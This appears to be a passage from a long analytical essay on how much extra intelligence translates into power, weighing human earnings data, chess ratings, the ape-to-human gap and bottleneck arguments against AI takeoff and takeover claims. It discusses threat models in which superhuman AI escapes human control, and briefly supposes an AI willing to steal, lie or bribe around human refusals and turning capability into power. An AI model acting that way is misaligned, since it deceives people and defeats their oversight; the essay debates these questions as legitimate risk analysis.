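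The plateau may also be peculiar to the Swedish data. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) repeated the analysis with similar records for 336,000 Finnish men. The two countries look almost identical for the lower 90 percent of earners. Above that, average ability in Finland keeps rising with earnings, and rises faster near the top. Earnings also increase with ability across the whole scale, most steeply among the highest scorers.

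Terviö calls the difference a mystery. Perhaps the highest-earning Swedes take more of their income as profits from their own businesses, which wage records miss, or perhaps future top earners in Sweden didn't try very hard on the test. The Finnish records replace the very highest wages with a single typical figure, but that should flatten the curve near the top, so it can't explain why the curve gets steeper. The evidence for the plateau therefore looks weaker than its publicity suggested. In both countries, top earners score well above average, but most are not geniuses. In Finland, the average test score of the top 1 percent of earners was at about the 80th percentile.

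*Has Cognitive Ability Become More Important for Education and the Labor Market?* compares two generations of Americans and finds that cognitive ability mattered more for income than family background did, particularly in the later generation. But family background is not the same as an inherited fortune, and surveys like these include very few heirs.

### Does the benefit ever stop?

*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) tested the popular idea that extra intelligence is useless or harmful above an IQ of about 120. It used four studies that together followed 48,558 people in the United States and Britain, the earliest from 1957. People with higher ability in youth tended to have better results in most areas of education, work, health and social life. Ability explained between 0.2 and about 26 percent of the differences between people, depending on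 the outcome.

They then let the line bend, so that an extra point could matter more at some levels than at others. This explained only another 0.1 percent on average. Research on work has found similar results. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* cites a review that found a curved relationship between ability and job performance in only 5 to 6 percent of studies.

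People usually cite this result against the claim that intelligence stops helping, but it also counts against a threshold beyond which intelligence outweighs other factors. Such a threshold would make the line bend upwards, and the line is nearly straight. This evidence is limited because few people in these samples were far above average. In a representative sample of 48,558, we would expect about 1,100 people with an IQ above 130 and only about 65 above 145.

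The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth covers that range much better. In the 1970s, it identified 1,650 American 13-year-olds in the top 1 percent for mathematical reasoning. In *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females*, Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014) followed up with them about four decades later. By then, 4.1 percent had tenure at a major research university, 2.3 percent were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies, and 2.4 percent were lawyers at major firms. Together they had produced 85 books, 7,572 refereed articles and 681 patents, or about four or five articles per person and two patents for every five people.

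These are remarkable numbers for a group selected at age 13, but more than 90 percent of its members are in none of those three elite careers. Many participants also had ambitious families or took accelerated courses, so their test scores don't account for all of their success.

A more direct test for a limit is to compare very gifted people with each other. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) describe how researchers divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1 percent, into four groups by their test scores at age 13. More than 25 years later, the researchers checked who had a doctorate, a patent, a scientific or literary publication, or an income in the top 5 percent. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* concludes from research of this kind that, even among the gifted, there doesn't appear to be a level above which more aptitude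 stops mattering.

### Solving problems and holding power

Intelligence appears to matter more for invention than for power. According to research that Terviö cites, about 7 percent of the Finnish men with the highest score on a test of visual reasoning became inventors, compared with less than 1 percent of those below the median. An idea can work without anyone electing or promoting its inventor. But a country has only one prime minister, however many people would be good at the job, and whoever gets it needs the support of others. That would explain why the psychologist's interview predicted who became a chief executive better than the cognitive test did.

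Even in research, the value of one exceptional mind depends on the problem. Grace imagines that several people can solve mathematical problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. Adding more people of the same ability wouldn't help, so the first mind to solve a 10 would surpass all of humanity at that task while being only slightly better than the best mathematician. By contrast, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took something like a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his quickness.

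### Why small differences may mislead

One objection to this evidence is that these studies only compare humans, who may be too similar for the comparisons to reveal how much intelligence matters. Similarly, height hardly predicts who is the best player in a professional basketball league because everyone there is already tall, even though height is important in basketball.

The weak correlations among people, and the even weaker ones among chief executives, are compatible with intelligence having a very strong effect across larger gaps. Correlations shrink when the members of a group differ little in intelligence, which statisticians call restriction of range. Suppose that intelligence explains 64 percent of the differences in impact among minds of all kinds. In a group where intelligence varies only a fifth as much and everything else varies as before, it would explain only about 7 percent,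 although an extra unit of intelligence would have the same effect.

It may help to look instead at the marginal return to intelligence, the extra result from a little more of it, since a narrow range doesn't shrink that in the same way. In Grace's figures, the return on 30 IQ points is $6,000 to $18,500 a year. If the relationship stayed linear, 300 extra points would bring $60,000 to $185,000 a year, which is a comfortable salary but far from world domination. But if each point raised pay by 1 percent, as it roughly does in the American data that Jones used, 300 points would multiply pay by about 20.

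Neither figure is reliable. IQ only ranks people against other people, so a score of 400 has no defined meaning. Even if a line fits the data between 70 and 145, the relationship could take any form above that range. The human data neither rule out nor support a threshold above the human range.

Human lives are also short. If a gifted person's wealth or influence grows by 5 percentage points a year more than a rival's, the gifted person gains on the rival by a factor of about 7 over a forty-year career, which is far too little to make up a thousandfold deficit. The advantage then shrinks in the next generation, because children of very gifted parents are usually closer to the average. A mind no more intelligent than a gifted human might do much better than any person has if it kept the same advantage for centuries.

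### How wide is the human range?

Grace cites chess to dispute that people are nearly identical. The writer Magnus Vinding also disputes this in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, where he criticises an imaginary scale on which a rat scores 30, a chimpanzee 60, a village idiot 90, an average person 98 and Einstein 100, with future AI hundreds of points higher. On that scale, a machine that reached the level of the village idiot would pass Einstein almost at once.

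In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results. A player rated d points above their opponent has an expected score per game of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half.

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 700 | 98.3% |
| 2,000 | 99.999% |

In chess, people occupy a large part of the Elo rating scale. Vinding puts an early beginner at about 300, a novice at 800 and an expert at 2,000 or a little more. Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2,882 is the highest rating any person has reached. Taken literally, the Elo formula gives the beginner one point in nearly three million games against him. Computers first beat a novice in the 1950s but didn't beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997, when they had about a million times more computing power. According to Grace,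 the gap between the best and worst human players is about 2,000 points, while estimates of the gap between amateurs and random moves range from 400 to 2,800.

Vinding also argues that there isn't much room above Carlsen, citing estimates that a perfect player would be rated about 3,600. That ceiling now looks too low. By 2025, some computer rating lists had the strongest program, Stockfish, at about 3,650, which would give Carlsen an expected score of little more than 1 percent against it. The comparison is rough because programs on those lists play each other rather than people. Most of their games also end in draws, which keeps the top ratings close together.

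In chess, skill can make up for a material disadvantage. In 2016, the program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, and gave him a head start in each, such as an extra pawn. Komodo won the match 2.5 to 1.5. But a grandmaster with an extra queen and plenty of time to think should beat any program.

The four decades that computers took to cross the human range in chess may reflect how they were programmed more than how widely human ability varies. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero began with only the rules of chess and overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training. It needed thousands of specialised chips and benefited from decades of research, so the four-hour figure is also misleading. Still, the time a machine takes to cross the human range clearly depends on how people build it.

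Chess ratings also probably don't measure general ability. A person can climb from 300 to 1,500 in a few years of practice without becoming any more intelligent, and Carlsen could study centuries of other people's games. When Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues combined the available studies in 2016, chess skill correlated with reasoning ability at only about 0.24, so reasoning explained about 6 percent of the variation in skill. The enormous range in chess skill therefore mostly reflects differences in training and in talent for one game. It shows that similar brains can perform very differently, which is a good reason to distrust the scale Vinding criticizes, where the village idiot is right next to Einstein. But it can't establish that people differ widely in general intelligence, so Grace's reply only partly answers the objection about restricted range.

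## Would a mind above ours repeat the step from ape to human?

No person has ever been far above the human range of intelligence, so comparisons between people can't show what such a mind could do. Writers on AI therefore rely heavily on the gap between humans and other apes, the one large gap in ability that ended in dominance. *Which AI Risks Matter?* (Campanella, 2024) refers to the worry this gap inspires by a common name, the "gorilla problem". Humans and gorillas share almost 98 percent of their genes, but humans decide what happens to gorillas.

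The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A modest biological change separated humans from other apes.
2. That change gave humans enormously more power than other apes have.
3. A change of similar size beyond the human level is possible.
4. So a mind that had undergone it could have as much power over humans as humans have over apes.

The conclusion also depends on the gain being repeatable. Someone could accept all three premises and still think humans took a step that a species can take only once. The word "gave" is also too strong. Human brains reached their modern size hundreds of thousands of years before anyone farmed, so the biological change can't have been enough by itself.

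### Growing brains and cheap lighting

Yudkowsky argued in detail in 2013 that the gain can be repeated. He thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in better algorithms, meaning the way a brain processes information, more than in brain size. If a hominin three million years ago had needed only a brain four times as large to become human, evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner, because strong selection can change an organ's size quickly.

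He emphasizes that hominin brains grew while their algorithms were improving. An animal has a limited supply of energy to divide between its brain, its immune system and everything else. Natural selection tends to move energy to wherever it adds most to the number of offspring, until an extra calorie would add about the same number anywhere. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do its usual work on 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra thinking added little to the number of offspring, the brain would shrink and the body would use the saved energy elsewhere, but hominin brains grew.

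Yudkowsky compares this with lighting. When bulbs become more efficient, a household that already has all the light it wants will spend less. But cheaper light may lead a household to light the hallway and the garden too, and its total spending can then rise, which economists call the Jevons paradox. If the price of an hour of light falls from 10 cents to 5, a household that used to buy 100 hours for $10 will spend $7.50 if it now buys 150 hours and $15 if it buys 300. Its spending rises only if its use more than doubles, so a rising bill is a sign that extra light is still worth a lot. By the same reasoning, growing brains are a sign that extra thinking was still worth a lot to hominins.

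He adds that evolution did not take ten times as long to make each improvement as the one before. This fits the fossil skulls, which show that hominin brains grew faster in the last two million years than before. But he thinks selection for intelligence probably grew stronger during this time, which could have hidden diminishing returns.

The lighting comparison suggests other explanations too. A household may buy more light because its income has gone up, or because its members have learned to read. Similarly, cooking, tools and help with childcare gave hominin mothers more energy, and a growing culture gave each child more to learn. Brains could have grown for these reasons even if their algorithms had stayed the same.

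Large brains may also have helped our ancestors mainly in competing with each other. Yudkowsky himself describes human brains as mostly adapted to "modeling and outwitting other humans". In such a contest, cleverer individuals have more children, but their rivals' descendants become cleverer too. Brains can then keep growing without the species gaining any power over the rest of the world.

Brain growth also stopped. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, and some people have unusually large heads even though their mothers survived childbirth, so the birth canal isn't a rigid limit. Yudkowsky infers that recent evolution hasn't strongly selected for larger brains. He warns against concluding that extra intelligence had stopped achieving anything, since people who achieve more don't necessarily have more children. John von Neumann, his usual example of extreme ability, had only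 one. That is a fair point, but it weakens his own argument equally. If the number of offspring is a poor guide to what intelligence can achieve, then the earlier growth of brains isn't good evidence that more intelligence brings much more power.

His more modest conclusion is better supported. The human lineage did not need a brain a hundred times larger to go from making stone flakes to building spacecraft, which counts against the view that each small gain in ability must require exponentially more hardware.

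### Was accumulating knowledge a one-time gain?

Yudkowsky then weighs how much of the human lead came from individual brains. Humans landed on the Moon, but they are also far more numerous than chimpanzees and can talk to each other. We can't credit better brains with any share of the achievement that we already credit to numbers or writing.

His first reply is that the causes worked together. Chimpanzees wired together so that they could transfer skills directly would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. But an opponent can accept this and still argue that speech and writing changed how thinking accumulates across people and centuries. If that change could happen only once, a more intelligent mind can't gain by repeating it.

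But humanity could be, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "more like 1% over the threshold than 99% over it". People share knowledge slowly, and every child has to start from nothing. AIs might copy whole skills into one another, or run thousands of Einstein-level copies that share their thoughts.

His own answer is that the first 1 percent may have been worth more than the other 99. A simple model can show how. Suppose each of N people contributes one unit of thinking, and what a society can do depends on its largest store of knowledge. If nobody can build on anyone else's thinking, that store is 1, what one person can work out alone. If others can build on a fraction c of each person's thinking, the store is about 1 + cN.

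| Number of people | Fraction others can build on | Largest store of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | about 11 |
| 1,000 | 100% | about 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1% | about 1 million |
| 100 million | 100% | about 100 million |

A thousand people who share a little do better than a hundred million who share nothing. But a hundred million people who share 1 percent do a thousand times better than a thousand who share everything. In the larger population, the first 1 percent of sharing multiplies the store by a million. The remaining 99 percent multiplies it by a hundred, which would still be an enormous lead.

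Another simple model gives the opposite result. If a skill passes down a single line of teachers and each learner acquires it intact with probability p, it lasts 1/(1 − p) generations on average. That is 10 generations at p = 0.9, 20 at 0.95 and 1,000 at 0.999, so the same increase in p adds more generations as p approaches 1. We already have part of this gain, because books and computers preserve much that teachers would once have lost.

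Yudkowsky also asks why, if speech was the decisive step, the printing press and the industrial revolution seem to have brought greater returns than speech or writing did. This is a good question for anyone who believes in a one-time gain. The example suggests that more big steps in sharing knowledge may be possible, but since printing did not change anyone's brain, it gives no reason to think those steps require a superior mind.

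### From zero to one

Vinding bases a general objection on the one-time gain. He thinks humans differ from chimpanzees by two steps "from zero to one" that nobody can take again. Humans went from having no symbolic language to having one they can use to do physics, and from having no cumulative technology to having farms, machines and libraries.

A greater mind could only extend these human advances. Astronomers already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so there is little left to gain except precision. Biologists may refine the theory of evolution, but they can't repeat the step from having no such theory to having one. People harvest hundreds of quintillions of joules of energy a year, while other animals harvest only what they digest. Harvesting more would be a change of degree. Vinding also points out that most of these advances came through culture, long after the first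 humans appeared.

He applies the same reasoning to the idea that future minds will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson's reply that goldfish don't understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas people have whole sciences devoted to minds. The writer Ramez Naam considers the extreme case of a computer built around a star. Physicists can already calculate how much it could compute, and how long messages between several such computers would take at the speed of light.

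This argument is convincing about our ability to understand a superior mind in outline, but less reassuring about our ability to deal with one. Anyone who knows the rules of chess understands the goal of a chess program, and will still lose to it. Likewise, a physicist can calculate the limits of a star-sized computer without knowing what it will do next.

Whether something counts as a step from zero also depends on how we describe it. Chimpanzees and bumblebees can learn from each other skills that they failed to invent, so human culture did not begin from nothing. Humans also lack some abilities completely, and Yudkowsky lists rewriting one's own source code, expanding onto new hardware, and carrying out very long chains of reasoning without error. A mind that gained any of these would also go from zero to one. He remarks that every gain is one-time in a sense, because nobody can invent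 the steam engine twice, yet new inventions kept coming.

Vinding's objection is therefore a reason not to predict the next step from the size of the human lead over apes. If language and technology produced most of that lead, the next step could be much smaller. It could also be larger, since his argument doesn't estimate how many steps remain.

### Chimpanzees were not selected for technology

Another explanation for the jump is that natural selection did not favour skill at technology and culture in chimpanzees, because such skill did too little for a chimpanzee's own offspring. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) infers that fairly simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at both. Once these skills began to help our ancestors reproduce, selection favoured them and they improved fast. In his view, evolution improves gradually at whatever it selects for but can make sudden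 jumps in everything else.

This would make the human lead over chimpanzees a misleading guide. People don't have such an advantage at the things chimpanzees do need to do, and the apes in Herrmann's experiments were far better than toddlers at getting food with a stick. A mind above ours would compete with people who have spent centuries deliberately improving their technology, not with animals that never tried to, so the same improvement in ability should open a smaller gap. Christiano argues that because AI developers try to make every system useful, a slightly worse version should come before each very powerful one and have almost as large an effect on the world.

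In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo finds this plausible but far from fully convincing. He divides it into two claims and makes very rough guesses at their probabilities. He gives a 50 percent chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue all the simple but powerful improvements to AI. If the claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 15 percent.

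He also considers why other animals have so little culture. He gives 45 percent probability to Christiano's explanation, that selection didn't directly favour it. The difficulty with that explanation is that many animals have evolved to help each other despite problems similar to those of language, which needs both a speaker and a listener who trusts what it hears. He gives 40 percent to advanced culture being of little use to an animal until its other abilities are good enough, and 15 percent to it being too complex for such an animal to acquire. If either of the last two is right, an AI could also improve abruptly once it had the prerequisites.

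People overlook simple ideas too. Many AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early kind in 1969. Ngo adds that an automatic training process, rather than the developers, determines the details of a neural network. Developers may reward whatever tasks are easiest to measure and hope that broader ability follows. Important abilities would then appear as side effects, much as they did in evolution.

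A commenter on Ngo's essay replied that Christiano's argument only needs developers to aim at usefulness, which evolution didn't do, and doesn't need them to be excellent at finding improvements. This answers the complaint about overlooked ideas better than the one about side effects, because developers who reward an imperfect measure of usefulness are selecting for something other than what they intended.

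Yudkowsky himself replied in an online exchange in September 2021 that it doesn't matter what evolution was selecting for (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He argues that a small number of genetic changes turned an ape into a species that could eventually build nuclear plants, although natural selection had only ever rewarded things like chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals. He concludes that there must be designs for which a small change brings a great deal of general ability. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's "tech" but nothing like 10 percent of its impact.

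He is right that the human case proves such designs exist, but it doesn't show how common they are or whether any more lie above the human level. The spaceship question also compares a wild animal with a civilisation. Like chimpanzees, people 100,000 years ago didn't get a tenth of the way to the Moon, though their brains were essentially the same as ours.

Christiano answered that he expects AI to overtake human researchers when it improves things about as fast as they do, which would mean doubling its abilities in about a year. He sees no reason why AI would first need to double them in ten seconds. He argued that cultural evolution likewise overtook biological evolution when it became as fast, without first becoming infinitely fast. Yudkowsky asked in reply when exactly in hominin history intelligence had been as fast as evolution, and doubted that anyone could measure this.

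In the near term, Christiano expected bad coding assistants, then slightly less bad ones, which would greatly speed up programming before anything more drastic happened. He thought the assistant available in 2021 was not yet useful. By the end of 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs, and people had found the many versions in between increasingly useful. That fits his account better than one in which AI goes from useless to overwhelming at once. But Yudkowsky had also expected coding tools to keep improving in jumps, and his confident predictions are about what happens later.

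### Is human evolution evidence about AI at all?

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) goes further than Christiano. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden increase in an AI's abilities across many areas. Pope thinks we know why something similar happened to humans, and that the cause doesn't apply to AI.

An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies. Only its genes carry over, and they change very slowly. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one in the same time. If culture preserves even one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, knowledge builds up about 100,000 times as fast as it could through evolution alone. Brains improved smoothly all along, and progress sped up sharply when culture began to preserve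 what they learned.

AI developers have no such bottleneck to remove. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than training millions of small models for a lifetime each, deleting them all and then slightly adjusting the design. Each new model starts from scratch, but it uses so much more computing power than the last that reusing the earlier work would save relatively little.

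The biology is too simple, though. Chimpanzees and songbirds also learn from each other, so other species were already passing on what they learned from one generation to the next. The speed is also wrong for most of prehistory. Hominins passed on stoneworking for well over a million years while their tools stayed simple. If culture ran 100,000 times faster than evolution from the start, that long delay needs explaining. Pope's figure is better read as an estimate of how fast culture can move once people have enough to build on and enough others to learn from.

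*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, disputes the "no" in Pope's title. It argues that if civilisation had developed by steady gains over millions of years, people would surely count that as evidence against sudden jumps in AI, so the sudden jump that did happen must count at least slightly in favour of them. This is correct as probability, but the effect can be small. Suppose we would see a jump like ours 60 percent of the time if intelligence generally has thresholds, and 40 percent of the time if it doesn't. Someone who started out 50 percent confident that it has thresholds should then become 60 percent confident. Even that shift may be too large, because only a species that had made the jump could ask the question.

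Pope still thinks AI could advance very fast by other routes. AIs may contribute to AI research, or collect their own training data, for example by running biology experiments in a rapid cycle. He expects either to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, since neither would release a learning process orders of magnitude faster than everything before it. Mowshowitz responds that AIs improving AIs looks much like humans working out how to teach other humans. If an AI could do the work of a human researcher, and developers ran many fast copies of it, he sees no reason why research shouldn't speed up by orders of magnitude.

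By this point the two are arguing mainly about the speed of such a process rather than about apes. That speed depends on how much each round of AI research improves the next, which is the condition for Good's intelligence explosion, and the fossil record provides no evidence about it.

### If a mind can understand anything, can another surpass it?

Another objection is that humans already have the highest kind of mind, so nothing could stand above them as they stand above apes. The physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that can be understood. Other minds might be faster or have more memory, but people can make up for that with computers and notebooks.

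Yudkowsky discusses Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), in which a "General Intelligence Theorem" implies that any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable. The characters run human-level minds on fast computers, and there are no superintelligences. Yudkowsky traces the idea to the Church–Turing thesis in computer science. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, so in that sense no kind of computer is more powerful.

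Yudkowsky answers that someone can run a program without understanding what it does. An immortal person who never got bored could simulate John von Neumann's brain by hand on an endless paper tape. If that person had never been able to grasp linear algebra, they still wouldn't grasp it afterwards, although the simulated von Neumann would. Yudkowsky says that an immortal mouse would also be past the Church–Turing threshold, as most complex systems are, because the threshold is so low that being above it means very little.

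Time is another problem. At one step a second, a person would need about 32 years to do by hand what a chip running at a billion steps a second does in one second. Being able to reach the same answer eventually would not help that person in a conflict with the chip's owner.

Deutsch can reply that people do much more than follow instructions on a tape. They invent new concepts and break hard problems into parts they can handle, which no mouse does. Yudkowsky concedes that people seem able to use abstraction to understand every future technology they can now imagine. This isn't strong evidence, as he says, because people could hardly imagine a technology that was beyond them. He also suspects that some people can't learn linear algebra at all, which is hard to reconcile with a universal ability that everyone shares.

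He thinks a mind with truly general intelligence could give itself suitable new concepts for almost any solvable problem, rewriting its own code if necessary. Humans are well short of that. But he has no example of an important idea that humans could never understand, the way chimpanzees can never understand algebra, and perhaps nobody could recognise one. Universality might therefore rule out a gap of exactly the same kind as the one between apes and humans, though it would still allow a mind that solves in a week what would take human mathematicians centuries.

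### The argument since 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, returned to the comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book argues that people will by default lose control of superhuman AI, and that this could threaten humanity's survival. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the book's online supplement, restates the argument about apes more simply and cautiously than the 2013 paper did.

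Chimpanzee and human brains have the same main parts, and humans have no extra "engineering" module that explains the Moon landing. Human brains are three or four times larger and slightly upgraded, and our ancestors' brains changed a little at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that at least one threshold must lie along the way, just as a little more uranium can turn a reaction that dies out into one that runs away. They don't say what the threshold was, but it may have been communication, abstract thought, or several abilities that all had to be good enough at once. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, another page of the supplement, adds that nobody could have told by inspecting primate brains which ones would lead to a society that walks on the Moon.

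The supplement also accepts much of what the critics had said. It grants that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start, a view close to Pope's. But it suggests that something AI still lacks, such as good long-term memory, could make everything "click" once developers supply it.

Some of Yudkowsky and Soares's own figures count against a simple version of the comparison. They note that AI models can quickly grow by a factor of three or four, and that the models behind ChatGPT grew about a thousandfold in four years, from 1.5 billion adjustable parameters in GPT-2 to an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. That is about five successive fourfold increases, each comparable to the difference in size between a chimpanzee's brain and a human's. The models became far more capable, but none of those increases opened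 a gap like the one between apes and humans. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that size alone isn't enough and that the models still lack something else. But if the threshold could depend on anything, and no one can predict it, steady progress can never be evidence against it.

The AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas challenges the idea of a threshold directly. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, part of his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?*, he describes progress in AI as a "vertiginously steep yet continuous landscape" and asks on what principle anyone could pick one point on it as the threshold for human-level AI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to a single scale of intelligence also casts doubt on a threshold.

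These are good reasons not to expect a precise level of intelligence at which everything changes. They are weaker reasons to doubt a threshold in results, because a smooth change in a cause can have an abrupt effect, as it does in uranium. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that intelligence isn't a single quantity, but they reply in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* that animal intelligence isn't one either, and humans still far outperform chimpanzees.

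In their restatement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that thresholds "don't matter all that much" to their conclusion. Thresholds are a reason to act early, since hominins took millions of years to get halfway to the Moon and then finished the trip in days. But the book's main claim requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people, whether quickly or slowly, and that nothing else people have, such as their numbers, their institutions or their control of the machines, can make up for the difference. The comparison with apes can't establish the second requirement.

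## What would limit a much more intelligent mind?

Intelligence can't outweigh a factor that it needs and can't replace. Even the most intelligent mind possible could not beat a careful eight-year-old at noughts and crosses, because the game is a draw whenever both sides play correctly. In other cases, extra intelligence may fail because nobody can calculate what happens next, because an experiment takes years however well it is designed, or because someone else owns the equipment.

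Headroom is the gap between the best performance reached so far at a task and the best possible. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, and some important technologies have little. For example, light in a vacuum would take about 37 milliseconds to travel from New York to London and back, and a signal through the fastest cable takes about 59. Even a much more intelligent engineer could not halve that time.

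People often misjudge how much room for improvement remains, though. Computer scientists long trusted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about puzzles that require n yes-or-no choices satisfying a list of simple conditions. It holds that the time needed to solve the hardest of these puzzles must grow exponentially with n. Researchers used it to argue that many other computing tasks leave little room for faster methods. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that an OpenAI model had shown the hypothesis to be false. The limit that experts had relied on for decades did not exist, although programmers may take years to turn the proof into useful software.

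### Predicting and steering

Some systems are chaotic, meaning that tiny measurement errors grow exponentially. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of three bodies, such as stars, that pull on each other by gravity. He thinks even an incredibly powerful AI could predict such a system only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.

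More intelligence would improve weather forecasts only a little, because forecasters need better measurements. If an error doubles every two days, a rough figure for weather forecasts, then halving the initial error makes the forecast useful for two more days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds about 20 days, and a million times more precisely about 40. These gains are too generous for real weather, because errors in small gusts and eddies grow much faster, and meteorologists usually put the limit at around two weeks.

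A system that nobody can predict may still be steerable. When small changes have large effects, small pushes can redirect the system, provided someone keeps measuring and correcting. NASA engineers used this sensitivity in the combined pull of the Earth and the Moon to send the ISEE-3 spacecraft to a comet in 1985 with very little fuel. People can also prepare for storms they can't forecast, for example by building roofs.

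### Waiting for results

Suppose a project takes ten years, half of it spent thinking and half spent growing cells and running trials. Infinitely fast thought would cut the project to five years, only doubling its speed. If thinking took up 99 percent of the time, infinitely fast thought would make the project a hundred times faster.

If a fraction f of a project's time is spent thinking, and thinking becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. Programmers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the same argument about computers in 1967.

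| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

In the top row, a mind that thinks a hundred times faster than a person gains almost nothing over one that thinks ten times faster. When intelligence is multiplied by resources, by contrast, ten times the intelligence always brings ten times the impact. If the bottleneck arithmetic is right, extra intelligence hardly matters beyond some level, which is nearly the reverse of the threshold people usually have in mind.

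The formula assumes a fixed amount of physical work, but a better thinker may need less of it. Suppose the five years of laboratory work consist of twenty experiments in a row, each lasting three months. Someone who could find the answer in five experiments would finish them in fifteen months. If their thinking took no time, they would complete the ten-year project eight times faster. The project would still take at least three months unless they needed no experiments at all.

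Many projects also need things that other people control. The inventor of a drug needs a laboratory, patients who agree to a trial and a regulator's approval. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators, although all of them work.

This limit depends on how a mind behaves, unlike the speed of light. Amodei is describing AI that would not want to break laws or hurt people. An AI willing to steal, lie or bribe could ignore some refusals, but people might find out and switch it off.

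### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

An air force short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei applies this economic reasoning to intelligence, whose marginal return falls when something else is in short supply. The limits he lists are chaos, slow experiments, human rules, physical laws and a shortage of data. For example, particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few results to choose between them. A superintelligent physicist might not do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

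Amodei expects other factors to limit a superior intelligence severely at first and less over time, because it can work on the limits themselves. It might find a way to use cells in a dish for experiments that now require live animals, or improve how clinical trials work. He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world in days, since intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", and the idea that it would add very little.

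His main example is biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique such as a new kind of microscope, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. He thinks a lot more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. One reason is that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Another is that many could have been made years earlier. CRISPR, now a standard tool for editing genes, comes from a bacterial immune system. He says biologists had known about that system since the 1980s but took 25 years to realize they could edit genes with it.

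The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. Biologists noticed the repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in 1987 but didn't prove that they belonged to an immune system until 2007. The clue was that parts of the sequences matched viral DNA, which nobody could have spotted until researchers had sequenced enough viruses. Once biologists understood the system, they needed only about five years to turn it into an editing tool. A shortage of data therefore caused much of the 25-year delay. Hindsight also makes it easy to say that a cleverer person would have tried the idea sooner, because people forget the equally promising ideas that failed.

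Amodei forecasts what millions of AIs somewhat smarter than a Nobel Prize winner could achieve in five to ten years, but he gives little reason to think AI would stay near that level for so long. He expects AI to help build better AI, though with diminishing returns.

### Does power come from intelligence or from tools?

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives a different account of the limits. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming anything like a rival species. It distinguishes capability, meaning how well a system performs tasks, from power, meaning how much it can change its surroundings, and attributes human power to the use of tools, not to raw intelligence.

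If that is right, people should worry less about how intelligent a system is and more about what it can access. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend ordinary engineering controls, such as audits, fail-safes and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task requires.

They also expect AI's effects to arrive slowly. In slides that share the essay's title, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, such as a language model, building products on it, and the time people take to adopt those products and adapt to them. Electric motors followed this pattern. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with a motor gained little, and they took decades to redesign their buildings and working methods to benefit fully.

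The history of human culture supports much of this. Grace's Stone Age genius, for example, has far less power than an average American. But the argument depends on people keeping control of the tools. People got tools partly through intelligence, and a system that can invent and operate them might turn capability into power by itself. Cortés had far less power when he landed in Mexico than the empire he helped to overthrow. Competition may also weaken the controls. If a company earns more by letting its AI sign contracts or run a factory without supervision, its rivals will be tempted to do the same. The distinction between capability and power shows that a superior mind doesn't start with power, but it doesn't settle how hard it would be for such a mind to get it.

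### Getting around the limits

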